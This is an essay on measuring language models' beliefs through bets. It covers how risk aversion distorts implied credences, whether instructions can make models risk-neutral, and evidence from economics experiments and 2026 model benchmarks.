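# Instructing language models to act as risk-neutral expected-value maximizers

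## What a bet reveals about belief, and how risk attitude distorts it

If a user asks a language model how likely a bridge is to open on time, the model will give a number, but it is harder to find out whether that number has anything to do with how the model would act. Economists and philosophers had the same difficulty with people, and they usually dealt with it by offering bets and looking at the prices. A price depends on how probable the agent thinks the event is, but it also depends on the agent's attitude to risk, and the price alone does not show how much each contributes. One proposed way around this is to instruct the model to be risk-neutral. A prompt tells it to maximize expected value or to ignore risk, and the experimenter then reads its bets as if they depended only on its beliefs.

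### Belief as a price

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if event E happens and nothing otherwise. An agent who would trade it for a sure 70, but not for 69, seems to have a credence of about 0.7 in E. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, credit this idea of probabilities as trading prices to Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, two founders of the modern theory of subjective probability.

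The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had reached this idea earlier, in "Truth and Probability", published after his death in 1930. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) points to the passage in which Ramsey sets out to find "a purely psychological method of measuring belief". He thought betting was sound in principle but inexact, partly because extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot of it. So he began with a bet whose result does not depend on how much the agent values money. Suppose an agent prefers a good prize to a poor one and does not care whether a proposition E is true, apart from its effect on the prizes. If the agent is indifferent between getting the good prize if E is true and the poor one if it is false, or the reverse, then the agent's credence in E must be one half, however large the gap between the prizes. Ramsey used this case to build a scale of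 value, which let him infer other credences from other preferences.

Economists mostly use Savage's version, from 1954. As *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) summarizes it, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, and the agent has preferences among acts. If those preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, they determine both a probability for each event and a utility function, which is a scale of how much the agent values each consequence. Because bets reveal probability and utility only together, an observer who is wrong about one will also be wrong about the other.

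### Expected utility and attitudes to risk

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.5 has an expected value of 50. Expected utility replaces each payoff x in that sum with u(x), the value the agent puts on x. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey a short list of axioms chooses as if to maximize expected utility for some function u. The textbook by Bonanno (2015) gives the proof and shows that adding a constant to u or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the predicted choices.

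An agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. For a risk-neutral agent, this equals the expected value, and the utility function u is a straight line. A risk-averse agent would rather receive the expected value for certain than take the gamble, so its certainty equivalent is lower and u is concave, flattening as payoffs grow. A risk-seeking agent would rather take the gamble, so its certainty equivalent is higher and u steepens as payoffs grow. Utility curvature is how far u departs from a straight line in either direction.

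None of these attitudes is a mistake. Bonanno writes that rationality "does not and cannot dictate" which one a person should have. If an agent is risk-neutral and prefers more money to less, an observer can predict its choice between any two money gambles from their expected values. Knowing only that an agent is risk-averse, however, is often not enough to predict its choice. It might or might not take a sure 28 over an even chance of 10 or 50, depending on how sharply its utility curve bends.

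Curvature can also have more than one source. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a set of tests of language models by researchers at Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who prefers a small sure sum to a small chance of a large one may dislike risk, or may have no use for the large sum. Economic models often combine both in one parameter, which is usually enough for recovering a credence from a price.

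### From credence to price

Suppose that u(x) = x^a for some positive exponent a. This is the most common curve in the literature: a = 1 is risk neutrality, a below 1 is risk aversion, and a above 1 is risk seeking. The agent has credence p in E and must choose between the ticket and a sure amount c. The ticket's expected utility is p × 100^a, since the losing branch pays 0 and contributes nothing. The sure amount has utility c^a. The agent is indifferent when

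c^a = p × 100^a,

and dividing by 100^a and taking the a-th root gives

c/100 = p^(1/a).

With a = 1, the price is the credence times 100. With a = 0.5 and a credence of 0.5, the price is 100 × 0.5² = 25, so an observer who assumes risk neutrality will infer a credence of 0.25. Milder curvature causes a smaller error, but with a = 0.8 the same credence still gives a price of about 42 instead of 50.

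| Credence in E | Price if a = 1 | Price if a = 0.8 | Price if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 22 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 42 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 64 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 88 | 81 |

The relative error is largest for unlikely events. An agent with a = 0.5 who believes E has a 10% chance will sell the ticket for 1, so the naive reading gives a probability of 1%, a tenth of the agent's actual belief.

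The same formula gives the decision threshold, the probability above which an agent takes the bet. If the alternative is a sure 25, a risk-neutral agent takes the ticket if its credence exceeds 0.25, while the agent with a = 0.5 takes it only if its credence exceeds 0.5. An observer who sees the second agent turn the ticket down learns only that its credence is at most 0.5.

The observer can learn more by also asking the agent to price a ticket that pays 100 if E does not happen. If the agent is risk-neutral and its credences are coherent, the two prices add up to 100. The agent with a = 0.5 and credence 0.5 will price each ticket at 25, for a total of 50, and someone who assumed risk neutrality would conclude that its beliefs are incoherent. Someone who assumes instead that its credences add up to 1 can solve 0.25^a + 0.25^a = 1 to get a = 0.5, and so a credence of 0.5. But this method assumes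 coherence, which may be one of the things being tested in a language model.

Risk aversion does not always lower the apparent credence. Economists often ask for a probability and pay by the quadratic scoring rule, which starts from a fixed reward and deducts an amount proportional to the squared distance between the report and the outcome. With a top payment of $100, a report of ½ earns $75 whatever happens, so a risk-averse person shades their report towards ½. Harrison and colleagues calculate that someone with a power utility function and a = 0.57 reports 34 when their credence is 0.3, which overstates their confidence in E, and 66 when it is 0.7. By the formula above, the same person with a credence of 0.3 would price the ticket at only about 12, which makes them look far too doubtful.

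### Measuring the curve

If the exponent were known, any of these errors could be corrected. Researchers usually estimate it by offering lotteries with stated probabilities, so that the subject has no belief to form and only their attitude to risk can vary.

*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) presents the best-known instrument, a price list of ten choices between a safe lottery paying $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one paying $3.85 or $0.10. The probability of each lottery's higher payoff is 1/10 in the first row and rises by 1/10 per row until it is certain in the tenth. The safe lottery has the higher expected value in the first four rows, by 16 cents in the fourth, and the risky lottery has the higher expected value in the rest. A risk-neutral person therefore makes four safe choices and then switches, and a later switch indicates risk aversion. Holt and Laury write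 utility as x^(1−r), so their r is 1 − a. An agent with a = 0.8 makes five safe choices, and one with a = 0.5 makes six.

About two thirds of Holt and Laury's 212 subjects made more than four safe choices, even though no prize was above $4. When they multiplied the payoffs by 20 and paid in cash, the average rose from 5.2 safe choices to 6.0, and at 90 times the original stakes it reached 7.2. With hypothetical payoffs at the same scales, it stayed around 5. This is a problem for applying the method to language models, since nearly all the bets people offer them are hypothetical. The rise with real stakes also means that a curve measured at one stake size may be wrong at another. Holt and Laury warn against assuming risk neutrality when analysing behaviour.

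A more direct approach is to look for the certainty equivalent itself, the point where a model's preference switches from the gamble to a sure amount. Mikaelson and colleagues offer a model a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (points in a game) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and present each of the eleven choices 50 times. People tend to name a high price when selling a gamble and a low one when buying it, so asking for a price, though easier, makes the same person look risk-seeking and then risk-averse. Holt and Laury used choices for this reason.

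The third option is to collect many choices and fit a curve to all of them at once. Real choosers are inconsistent, so the fit needs a term for noise. Holt and Laury set the probability of choosing option A at

U_A^(1/μ) / (U_A^(1/μ) + U_B^(1/μ)),

where U_A and U_B are the expected utilities of the options. As μ approaches zero, the chooser always takes the better option; as μ grows, the choice approaches a coin flip. With μ = 0.1, a risk-neutral chooser still takes the safe lottery in the fifth row about 28% of the time, though the risky one is worth more. Without such a term, noise can pass for caution. Someone who flipped a coin in every row would average five safe choices, which Holt and Laury's scale classes as slightly risk-averse. For their cash data they estimated μ at 0.134 and r at 0.269, with a further parameter that lets risk aversion grow with the stakes. At very small stakes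 that corresponds to an exponent a of roughly 0.73.

People also typically give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A utility curve fitted without accounting for this may absorb some of the effect, so its exponent would reflect how people weight probabilities as well as how they value money.

Once the curve is known, the observer can correct the bets. For example, if someone known to be risk-averse reports 67% under the quadratic scoring rule, their actual belief must be higher than 67%. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, made such corrections for 140 people, who chose among lotteries and also made reports under a scoring rule, with prizes in both tasks between $0 and $100. They estimated risk attitude and belief together, so that uncertainty about a person's risk attitude carried over into the estimate of their belief.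 The corrected probabilities differed greatly from those they would have obtained by assuming risk neutrality.

### Why a model's bets matter

The simplest evidence of what a language model believes is its stated probability, the number it gives when asked how likely something is. But a model trained on millions of forecasts could learn to write plausible percentages that are unrelated to anything else it does. Bets provide a second kind of evidence, because an observer can use them to calculate an implied credence, the probability that would explain the model's choices under some assumption about its utility. If implied credences matched stated probabilities across many topics and kinds of bet, that would be some reason to think a single internal state produced both.

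There is an old worry about how much such a match would establish. Bonanno describes a utility function as only a tool for representing a person's ranking of gambles, and one could say the same of a credence inferred from choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that Savage's theorem does not rule out other formulas that represent the same preferences and fit the agent's psychology better, but still hold that inference to the best explanation favours reading the expected utility version as revealing what the agent believes and wants. That seems reasonable for people, who are generally assumed to have beliefs. Whether a language model has beliefs is the point in dispute, so the bets have to supply more of the evidence.

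A bet reveals little about a model's beliefs if its utility curve is unknown. Suppose a model says that E has a probability of 0.5, then accepts 25 for a ticket that pays 100 if E happens. The stated probability may have no connection to the bet. Or the model may believe the probability is 0.5 and have a power utility function with an exponent of 0.5, in which case the two answers are consistent. One response is to estimate how readily a model acts on a given belief. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) fits a curve for each model that relates its belief about a risk to its decision, and uses the area under the curve to measure risk attitude. But this method requires a measure of belief, which the bets were supposed to supply.

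Experimenters have also tried to design tasks for people in which the curvature of u doesn't affect the answer. Andersen and colleagues mention a method in which the subject compares a ticket on E with a ticket that pays the same prize at a known probability. Because the prizes are the same, the known probability at which the two tickets seem equally good is the subject's credence, whatever the shape of u. But the experimenter must find the exact point of indifference. Harrison and colleagues tested another design, the binary lottery procedure, in which a subject earns points under the scoring rule and the points become the percentage chance of winning $50 rather than $0. Someone who reports 30 for a red ball gets a 51% chance if the ball is red and a 91% chance if it is white. With only two possible prizes, the curvature of u doesn't matter, and the subject does best by maximizing the chance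 of winning, which means reporting the true credence. In their experiment, reports moved in the predicted direction, and the average report matched the risk-corrected estimates for subjects paid directly in money.

Telling a language model what to value seems much simpler. The prompt might say that the model should maximize expected value, that it is indifferent to risk, or that each point is worth as much as the last. A persona prompt, which assigns the model a character, occupation or set of traits, could do the same by casting it as a risk-neutral trader. If the instruction works as intended, a becomes 1 and the credence is the ticket price divided by 100, so the experimenter needs neither a price list nor a fitted curve. Recent models often choose in a nearly risk-neutral way without instruction, at least in simple lotteries. But to infer a belief from a price, the experimenter has to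 know that the curve is straight for that particular bet. An instruction could straighten the curve, leave it unchanged, or change both the curve and the credence.

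## What an instruction to be risk-neutral would have to do

An experimenter who tells a model to ignore risk needs to check whether the instruction worked. The obvious way is to offer the model a bet that a risk-neutral agent would take but a cautious agent with the same credence would refuse.

### The threshold for taking a bet

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure amount G and a bet that pays G/t if event E happens and nothing otherwise, where the experimenter picks t between 0 and 1. With G = 100 and t = 1/3, the bet pays 300 if E happens. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave small language models choices of this form. One of their prompts offers a flat fee of 100 for handling a case, or a larger fee paid only if some event occurs.

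A risk-neutral agent with credence p values the bet at p × G/t. It bets when this exceeds G, which means when p > t. An agent with the utility function x^a bets when

p × (G/t)^a > G^a,

and dividing by G^a and multiplying by t^a leaves

p > t^a.

G has dropped out, so the size of the stakes doesn't affect this kind of agent's choices. It did affect the choices of Holt and Laury's subjects, so the power curve is only an approximation for people. Since t is below 1, t^a is larger than t whenever a is below 1, so a cautious agent needs a higher probability before it will bet. With t = 1/3 and a = 0.5, the threshold is 0.577, so an agent with a credence of 0.5 takes the sure 100 over a bet worth 150 on average. With a = 0.8, the threshold is about 0.415, and an agent with the same credence takes the bet.

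| Payoff if E happens (sure amount 100) | Threshold if a = 1 | Threshold if a = 0.8 | Threshold if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 0.091 | 0.147 | 0.302 |
| 600 | 0.167 | 0.238 | 0.408 |
| 300 | 0.333 | 0.415 | 0.577 |
| 200 | 0.500 | 0.574 | 0.707 |
| 120 | 0.833 | 0.864 | 0.913 |

The curvature changes the agent's choice only when its credence lies between t and t^a. Below t, a risk-neutral agent and one with curved utility both refuse, and above t^a both accept. For a = 0.8 this band is never wider than about 0.08, and it is widest when t is close to 1/3. An experimenter who tests the instruction on events that the model finds nearly certain or nearly impossible will see risk-neutral choices whether or not the instruction had any effect.

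When a bet can lose points, a cautious agent's choice depends on how many points it thinks it already has. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses a bet that gains r points if an event occurs and loses one point if it does not. A risk-neutral agent takes the bet when its credence exceeds 1/(r + 1), so r = 2 again gives a threshold of one third. A cautious agent with a = 0.5 that starts with one point will end with three or none if it bets and one if it declines, so its threshold is 0.577 as before. If the same agent starts with 100 points, its threshold is 0.335. A prompt that doesn't mention a balance leaves the model to assume one, and a cautious model that assumes a large balance will look risk-neutral at small stakes.

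Smolin and Wilder pair each bet with two other wordings of the same decision. One states the threshold outright, and the other says that missing the event is r times as bad as a false alarm. A risk-neutral agent would act the same way under all three. The wording with an explicit threshold includes no payoffs, so the curvature of a model's utility function shouldn't affect its answer. If a model needs a higher probability to bet than to follow the stated threshold, its utility function may still be curved. But Smolin and Wilder, who found that weaker models often had a higher threshold for bets, leave open whether this is risk aversion or an effect of the wording.

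### Four possible effects of the instruction

Suppose an experimenter offers the bet at many values of t to a model with a = 0.5 and a credence of 0.5 in E. The model will bet as long as t is below 0.25, so an observer who assumes it is risk-neutral will infer that its credence is 0.25. The experimenter then adds a sentence telling the model to maximize expected value.

The instruction may work as the experimenter intends, straightening the curve and leaving the credence at 0.5. The switching point then moves to 0.5, and the observer reads the credence correctly.

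The instruction may also straighten the curve only partly. If it raises a from 0.5 to 0.8, the switching point moves to 0.42. The model now accepts the bet at t = 1/3, which it refused before, so an experimenter who offered only that bet would conclude that the instruction had worked.

Or the model may take the mention of expected value as a request to do a calculation. It writes that E has a probability of 0.5, multiplies 0.5 by 300 to get 150, and bets because 150 is more than 100. Its switching point will be the probability it wrote down.

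Finally, the instruction or the payoffs may change the model's probability estimate. "Risk" can mean the spread of possible payoffs, but in ordinary English it often means the chance of something bad. A model told to be indifferent to risk while judging whether a patient will develop a complication might treat the complication as less likely. A large payoff in the prompt might also make an event seem more or less probable to the model without any new evidence.

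The table shows what each effect predicts for this model. The column on tickets both ways gives the sum of the switching points for a bet on E and a bet against E.

| Effect | Switching point for E | Tickets both ways | Lotteries with stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a stays at 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.50 | Cautious |
| Curve straightens, credence stays | 0.50 | 1 | Risk-neutral |
| Curve straightens partly (a = 0.8) | 0.42 | 0.84 | Mildly cautious |
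| Model computes the bet from a written probability | The written number | Sum of the two written numbers | Risk-neutral if the arithmetic is right |
| Curve straightens but belief shifts to 0.42 | 0.42 | 1, if the new beliefs are coherent | Risk-neutral |

A partly straightened utility curve and a shifted belief can produce the same switching point for a bet on E. Offering the bet against E as well will often distinguish them, because leftover caution lowers both switching points, while a coherent shift in belief lowers one and raises the other. This test fails if the model becomes pessimistic about whichever outcome pays, because both switching points then fall, and their sum can be 0.84 even though the utility curve is straight.

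The more direct check is to ask for the probability before and after the payoffs appear. Yamin and colleagues first gave each model only the evidence and averaged five answers. Then, in a new context, they gave it the same evidence with a decision and its payoffs, and asked for both a probability and a choice. A difference between the two probabilities indicates that the payoffs moved the reported belief. A choice that doesn't fit the probability reported with it is a separate error, in which the model fails to apply the payoffs to its own probability. Because answers vary from run to run, Yamin and colleagues also estimated how far the two probabilities would differ by chance. After allowing for this, the six models' reported probabilities moved by 0.16 to 0.24 on average when the prompt forbade written reasoning. These were small models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and the prompts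 did not tell them to ignore risk.

### When the model computes its bet

Suppose two models both have a credence of 0.5 in E. One has a linear utility function and simply prefers the bet whenever the sure amount t is below 0.5. The other writes "0.5", multiplies it by the payoff, and bets whenever the product is larger than t. The two models will make the same choice at every value of t, so an observer can't tell them apart from their choices alone.

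The second model's approach is legitimate. An honest agent maximizing expected value would multiply its credence by the payoffs, as an insurer does when it sets a premium. If the number the model wrote is its credence, the bet it computed is the right one, and an experimenter who only wants good decisions has no reason to object.

A model's bets are not evidence that its written number is a credence if it computes the bets from that number. Suppose a model habitually writes "70%" when asked about construction deadlines, and this number influences nothing else it does. If it computes its bets from the number, it will bet as though its credence were 0.7, and its stated probability and implied credence will agree perfectly. They would agree just as well if it habitually wrote "20%". The agreement shows only that the model can multiply and follow instructions, so the bets don't give the experimenter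 a second measurement of the belief.

The wording of a prompt can make this more or less likely. Yamin and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to settle on a probability, use it to work out the expected value of each option, and choose the better one. Their direct prompt allows only a final block with a line for the probability and then a line for the decision. The model can't write out a calculation, but it has already written the probability when it chooses.

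With the direct prompt, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it had just written. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the rate was 5% to 8% for three of the six models. That prompt had told them how to turn the probability into a choice, so the lower rate does not show that their beliefs had become clearer. Instructions that spell out the calculation are the most likely to produce risk-neutral choices, but they are also the most likely to make the bet a copy of the stated probability. This makes it hard for one prompt to produce bets that are both risk-neutral and independent of that probability.

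Leaving out the request for a calculation may not be enough with stronger models. Smolin and Wilder think a language model need not decide by first producing a probability and then applying the rule in the prompt, but they observe that more capable models behave much more as if they did. An experimenter can at least avoid asking for the probability in the same context as the bet. Another option is to drop the assumption of risk neutrality. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test of stated probabilities against actions that holds under any utility function.

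### Why success in lotteries is not enough

Lotteries with stated probabilities are a natural test of an instruction because the experimenter knows the expected value of every option and can mark each choice right or wrong. But a prompt offering a 50% chance of 300 already contains both numbers the model must multiply, so the model can pass without forming any belief. The prompt also fixes the probability, so the payoffs have little chance to shift the probability the model uses. Two of the four possible effects, the computed bet and the shifted belief, therefore cause no visible trouble in a lottery, but both could when the same model has to judge whether a bridge will open on time.

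For bets on such events, the experimenter can't easily check the curve either. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, write that risk-neutral behaviour is easy to detect when probabilities are objective. Testing for it is much harder when they are subjective, because the experimenter can't easily find out whether a person's utility is a straight line without also inferring what the person believes.

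The usual answer is to measure the utility curve with lotteries and then use it to interpret the bets on events. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) presents a statistical model of this kind and applies it to language models. In that model, choices between lotteries depend only on utilities, while choices whose outcomes depend on an uncertain state of the world also depend on beliefs. A version fitted without lotteries left both utilities and beliefs poorly determined at realistic sample sizes. Adding lotteries helps if there are at least as many lotteries as possible consequences and the lotteries differ enough to determine each utility.

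This procedure assumes that the agent uses the same curve in both tasks, and it might not. Economists have distinguished known odds from unknown ones since Frank Knight did so in 1921, and many people dislike betting when they don't know the odds. A model might follow an instruction to maximize expected value in a lottery but still leave a margin for error when the probability is its own estimate. It might think that E has a probability of 0.5 but refuse to bet unless t is below 0.4, because it doesn't trust the estimate. This margin doesn't come from how the model values money, so measuring the utility curve wouldn't reveal it. Someone who assumed that the instruction had worked would conclude that the model's credence was 0.4.

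Lottery tests are still worth running, because a model that can't choose by expected value when the prompt gives the odds is unlikely to do so when it has to estimate the odds itself. But passing these tests shows only that the instruction can work under the easiest conditions.

### Paying people to be risk-neutral

Experimental economists had a similar problem with people, because some of the theories they wanted to test make definite predictions only if the experimenter knows the subjects' attitudes to risk. Their best-known solution was the binary lottery procedure, mentioned earlier, which pays subjects in chances of winning a prize. The statistician Cedric Smith proposed the idea in 1961. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf arrived at it independently and used it in a 1979 bargaining experiment, where the players negotiated over lottery tickets instead of money.

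Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008), in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, explain why it works in theory. If M is the larger prize, m the smaller one and p the probability of winning the larger, expected utility is

p × U(M) + (1 − p) × U(m).

Rescaling utility changes no choices, so one can set U(M) to 1 and U(m) to 0. Expected utility is then p. The shape of the subject's utility curve for money has no effect, because only two points on it are used and a straight line can be drawn through any two points.

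In the earlier choice between a sure 100 points and 300 points if E happens, suppose every three points add one percentage point to the agent's chance of winning $50. The sure 100 then gives a one-third chance of the prize. The bet gives the prize for certain if E happens and nothing otherwise, so the chance of winning it is the agent's credence in E. The agent should bet when that credence exceeds 1/3, even if its utility for dollars is sharply curved.

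Berg, Daley and colleagues extended the method in *Controlling Preferences for Lotteries on Units of Experimental Exchange* (1986) so that an experimenter could choose subjects' attitude to risk in advance. For example, if the chance of winning rises with the square of the points, subjects should become risk-seeking over points.

The payment scheme changes what is on offer so that the agent's utility, though unchanged, no longer affects the choice, whereas an instruction to be risk-neutral tries to change how the agent values the same offer, or at least how it acts. The scheme requires less of the agent. According to *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Oechssler and Sofianos, 2019), subjects need only prefer a higher chance of the better prize and treat a chance of winning a chance at that prize as equivalent to the overall probability of winning it.

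People did not always respond to this scheme as intended, though the early evidence was mostly encouraging. In the 1986 experiments, subjects chose between bets with equal expected values and different spreads. Subjects the scheme was meant to make risk-averse mostly chose the safer bet, and did so significantly more often than those it was meant to make risk-seeking. Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut also pooled data from several sealed-bid auctions with four bidders, where theory predicts that a risk-neutral bidder will offer three quarters of what the item is worth to them. Bidders who played for dollars offered more than that, and the excess grew by about 11 cents for each extra dollar of value. For newcomers playing for lottery tickets, it grew by about 5 cents, and by less than 1 cent when they came back for a second session. But bidders who had already played for dollars hardly changed their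 bidding when they switched to tickets. If habits formed under one kind of payment can survive a switch to another, a model's habits from training might well survive a sentence in a prompt.

Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink ran the most damaging test, reported in *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* (working paper 1995, journal article 1999). They paid one group in lottery tickets and another in money for a series of choices and valuations. The group paid in tickets deviated significantly further from risk neutrality. The gap grew when subjects had easy access to each option's expected value and a measure of its spread, so difficulty with the arithmetic was probably not the cause. Oechssler and Sofianos report that experimenters then effectively stopped using the lottery-ticket procedure.

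Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) reopened the question in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*. Many earlier tests had used auctions, where bidders might depart from the predictions because they misjudged one another, not because the payment scheme had failed. They used simple choices between lotteries instead. Their subjects were generally risk-averse when playing for money, and paying them in chances of winning produced a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality, which would count as partly straightening the curve.

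Oechssler and Sofianos then tested this method on 119 people in Heidelberg, paying them in tokens that were each worth a 1% chance of winning €5. In Holt and Laury's price list, only 17% of those with usable answers switched after the fourth row, as every expected-value maximizer should. In a second task, subjects chose one of four coin-flip lotteries, and 34% chose the one with the highest expected value. Only 11 of 110 people made the risk-neutral choice in both tasks. The distribution of price-list choices was statistically indistinguishable from that of 947 people who had done the task for money in the same laboratory. In the published version, Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021) again report that fewer than half behaved as if they were risk-neutral.

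Small stakes may be part of the explanation. Choosing the safe lottery in the fifth row cost a Heidelberg subject 3.5 tokens on average, or less than 18 cents, so subjects had little reason to think hard about it. But the subjects who played for money in the other studies had small incentives too, and the procedure should still have made some visible difference if it worked as intended. I would not expect much from a prompt that only described such a scheme to a model, since a model could easily treat the points as money, as many of these people seem to have done.

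Other ways of changing the payment seem to have worked better. Oechssler and Sofianos describe two experiments that paid people the average result of many plays of the same choice, such as 50 rounds of an auction with one bidding rule. Averaging removes most of the variation, so even a cautious person does best by choosing the option with the higher expected value. Most subjects did so in a version of Holt and Laury's task. An experimenter could tell a model that it will receive the average of a thousand draws. This suits lotteries with stated probabilities, but not bets on a single event, such as whether a bridge opens on time, because a thousand tickets on that event would all win or all lose together.

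Economists have also used the binary lottery idea to ask for probabilities directly, as in the experiment with red and white balls described earlier. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui describe a general version that pays a fixed prize if the error in a person's prediction is smaller than a random number. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule on probabilities they had already told their subjects, so the researchers knew what an accurate report would be. Someone who knows that the chance of a red urn is 80% has an 84% chance of winning the $8 prize if they report 80%. Reporting 70% lowers that chance only to 83%, and raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%.

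Many subjects who saw these figures moved their reports towards 50%. When Danz and colleagues removed the figures, false reports became much less common and the systematic bias disappeared. Since the subjects knew the true probability, the incentives had presumably changed their reports and not their beliefs. With a language model, an experimenter would have trouble telling a changed report from a changed belief, and a detailed account of the payoffs could distort the answer more than a plain question would.

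## How models choose when given no instruction about risk

To tell whether an instruction made a model more risk-neutral, an experimenter must first know how close to risk-neutral the model was without it. Several of the stronger models of 2026 were already nearly risk-neutral, at least in small lotteries with stated probabilities. The same models become cautious when the stakes rise or the prompt mentions a pension fund, and older and smaller models are cautious more often.

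### A coin flip for 20 tokens

The broadest evidence comes from Mikaelson and colleagues, who used the game described earlier. The model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which has an expected value of 10, and a sure amount from 5 to 15. The prompt asks the model which option is better for it, and does not mention expected value or risk. They fit a smooth curve to how often the model chooses each sure amount, and estimate the certainty equivalent as the amount at which the curve crosses 50%.

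The game was run on fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, where 10 is risk-neutral. On the power curve x^a, 7.57 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.71, close to the 0.73 that Holt and Laury's estimates imply for people at very small stakes. A model with that curve and a credence of 0.1 in an event would sell a 100-point ticket on it for about 4 points. The smaller models' averages changed less steadily across generations. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly risk-seeking at 10.02 and GPT-5.4 nano was risk-averse at 7.06, but all three sizes of GPT-5.6 were within about half a token of neutral.

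A value of 9.49 counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts are whole tokens. A risk-neutral agent prefers the gamble to a sure 9, is indifferent at 10, and prefers a sure 11 to the gamble. GPT-5.6 takes the sure amount at 10, so it switches from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10, and the fitted curve crosses 50% near 9.5.

A mildly cautious agent would produce the same number. Any agent whose certainty equivalent is between 9 and 10 takes the gamble at 9 and refuses it at 10, and on the power curve this includes every exponent from about 0.87 to 1. With an exponent of 0.87, a credence of 0.5 gives a ticket price of 45 instead of 50, and a credence of 0.1 gives a price of 7 instead of 10. The game can therefore rule out that GPT-5.6 is as cautious as GPT-4.1, but it can't show that GPT-5.6 is exactly risk-neutral.

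Mikaelson and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on the prompt's wording. They tried 37 rewrites, including one in archaic English, and 31 added sentences, such as a remark that the user's poker group would see the answer. Excluding the most variable fifth of these variants, the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6 moved by less than 0.01 tokens, while that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 moved by about 0.9. Opus 5's certainty equivalent also moved by 0.95 when the researchers swapped the order of the options, and by 1.46 when they presented all eleven sure amounts together instead of one at a time. The paper at one point describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but these figures measure spread, so it was the least stable.

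### Where the caution comes back

A second experiment used dollar gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value. The last two columns of the table give the discount, or how far the certainty equivalent fell below the expected value. The first two columns come from the 20-token gamble, in which the model chose either for itself or for a person.

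| Model | Tokens, for itself | Tokens, for a person | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | None | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 10.44 | 9.58 | Under 4% | Under 4% |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 9.50 | 9.50 | Under 4% | Under 4% |
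| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | 9.50 | 8.34 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 9.60 | 7.76 | – | – |

Even modest discounts on this gamble indicate substantial risk aversion, because it always pays at least half its expected value. On the power curve, an 8% discount corresponds to an exponent of about 0.4, and no positive exponent gives a discount as large as 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no discount at $10, so no single power curve fits its choices at both ends of the range. An experimenter who measured the model's curve with small gambles and then used it to interpret a bet worth millions would underestimate the model's credence.

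The prompt in this experiment gave the expected value of the gamble, so the models didn't need to do any arithmetic. Unlike Holt and Laury's subjects, the four frontier models became more cautious over hypothetical money. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be copying human choices in their training data, or that later training made them more careful where the consequences are larger, but are uncertain which explanation is right.

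Some models were cautious even at moderate stakes. In a set of dollar gambles with no story attached, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash remained nearly risk-neutral throughout. The results for GLM-5.2 imply that it would take any sure amount above about $65 over an even chance of $400 or nothing, and for Llama 4 Maverick the figure is about $123. Llama had looked neutral in the stakes experiment. In its written reasoning, it treated the decision-maker's attitude to risk as unspecified and picked a default that varied with the stakes, which may explain the difference. When a scenario supplied a decision-maker and a purpose, Llama was close to neutral in 20 of 21 cases. An instruction about risk could also supply the missing attitude.

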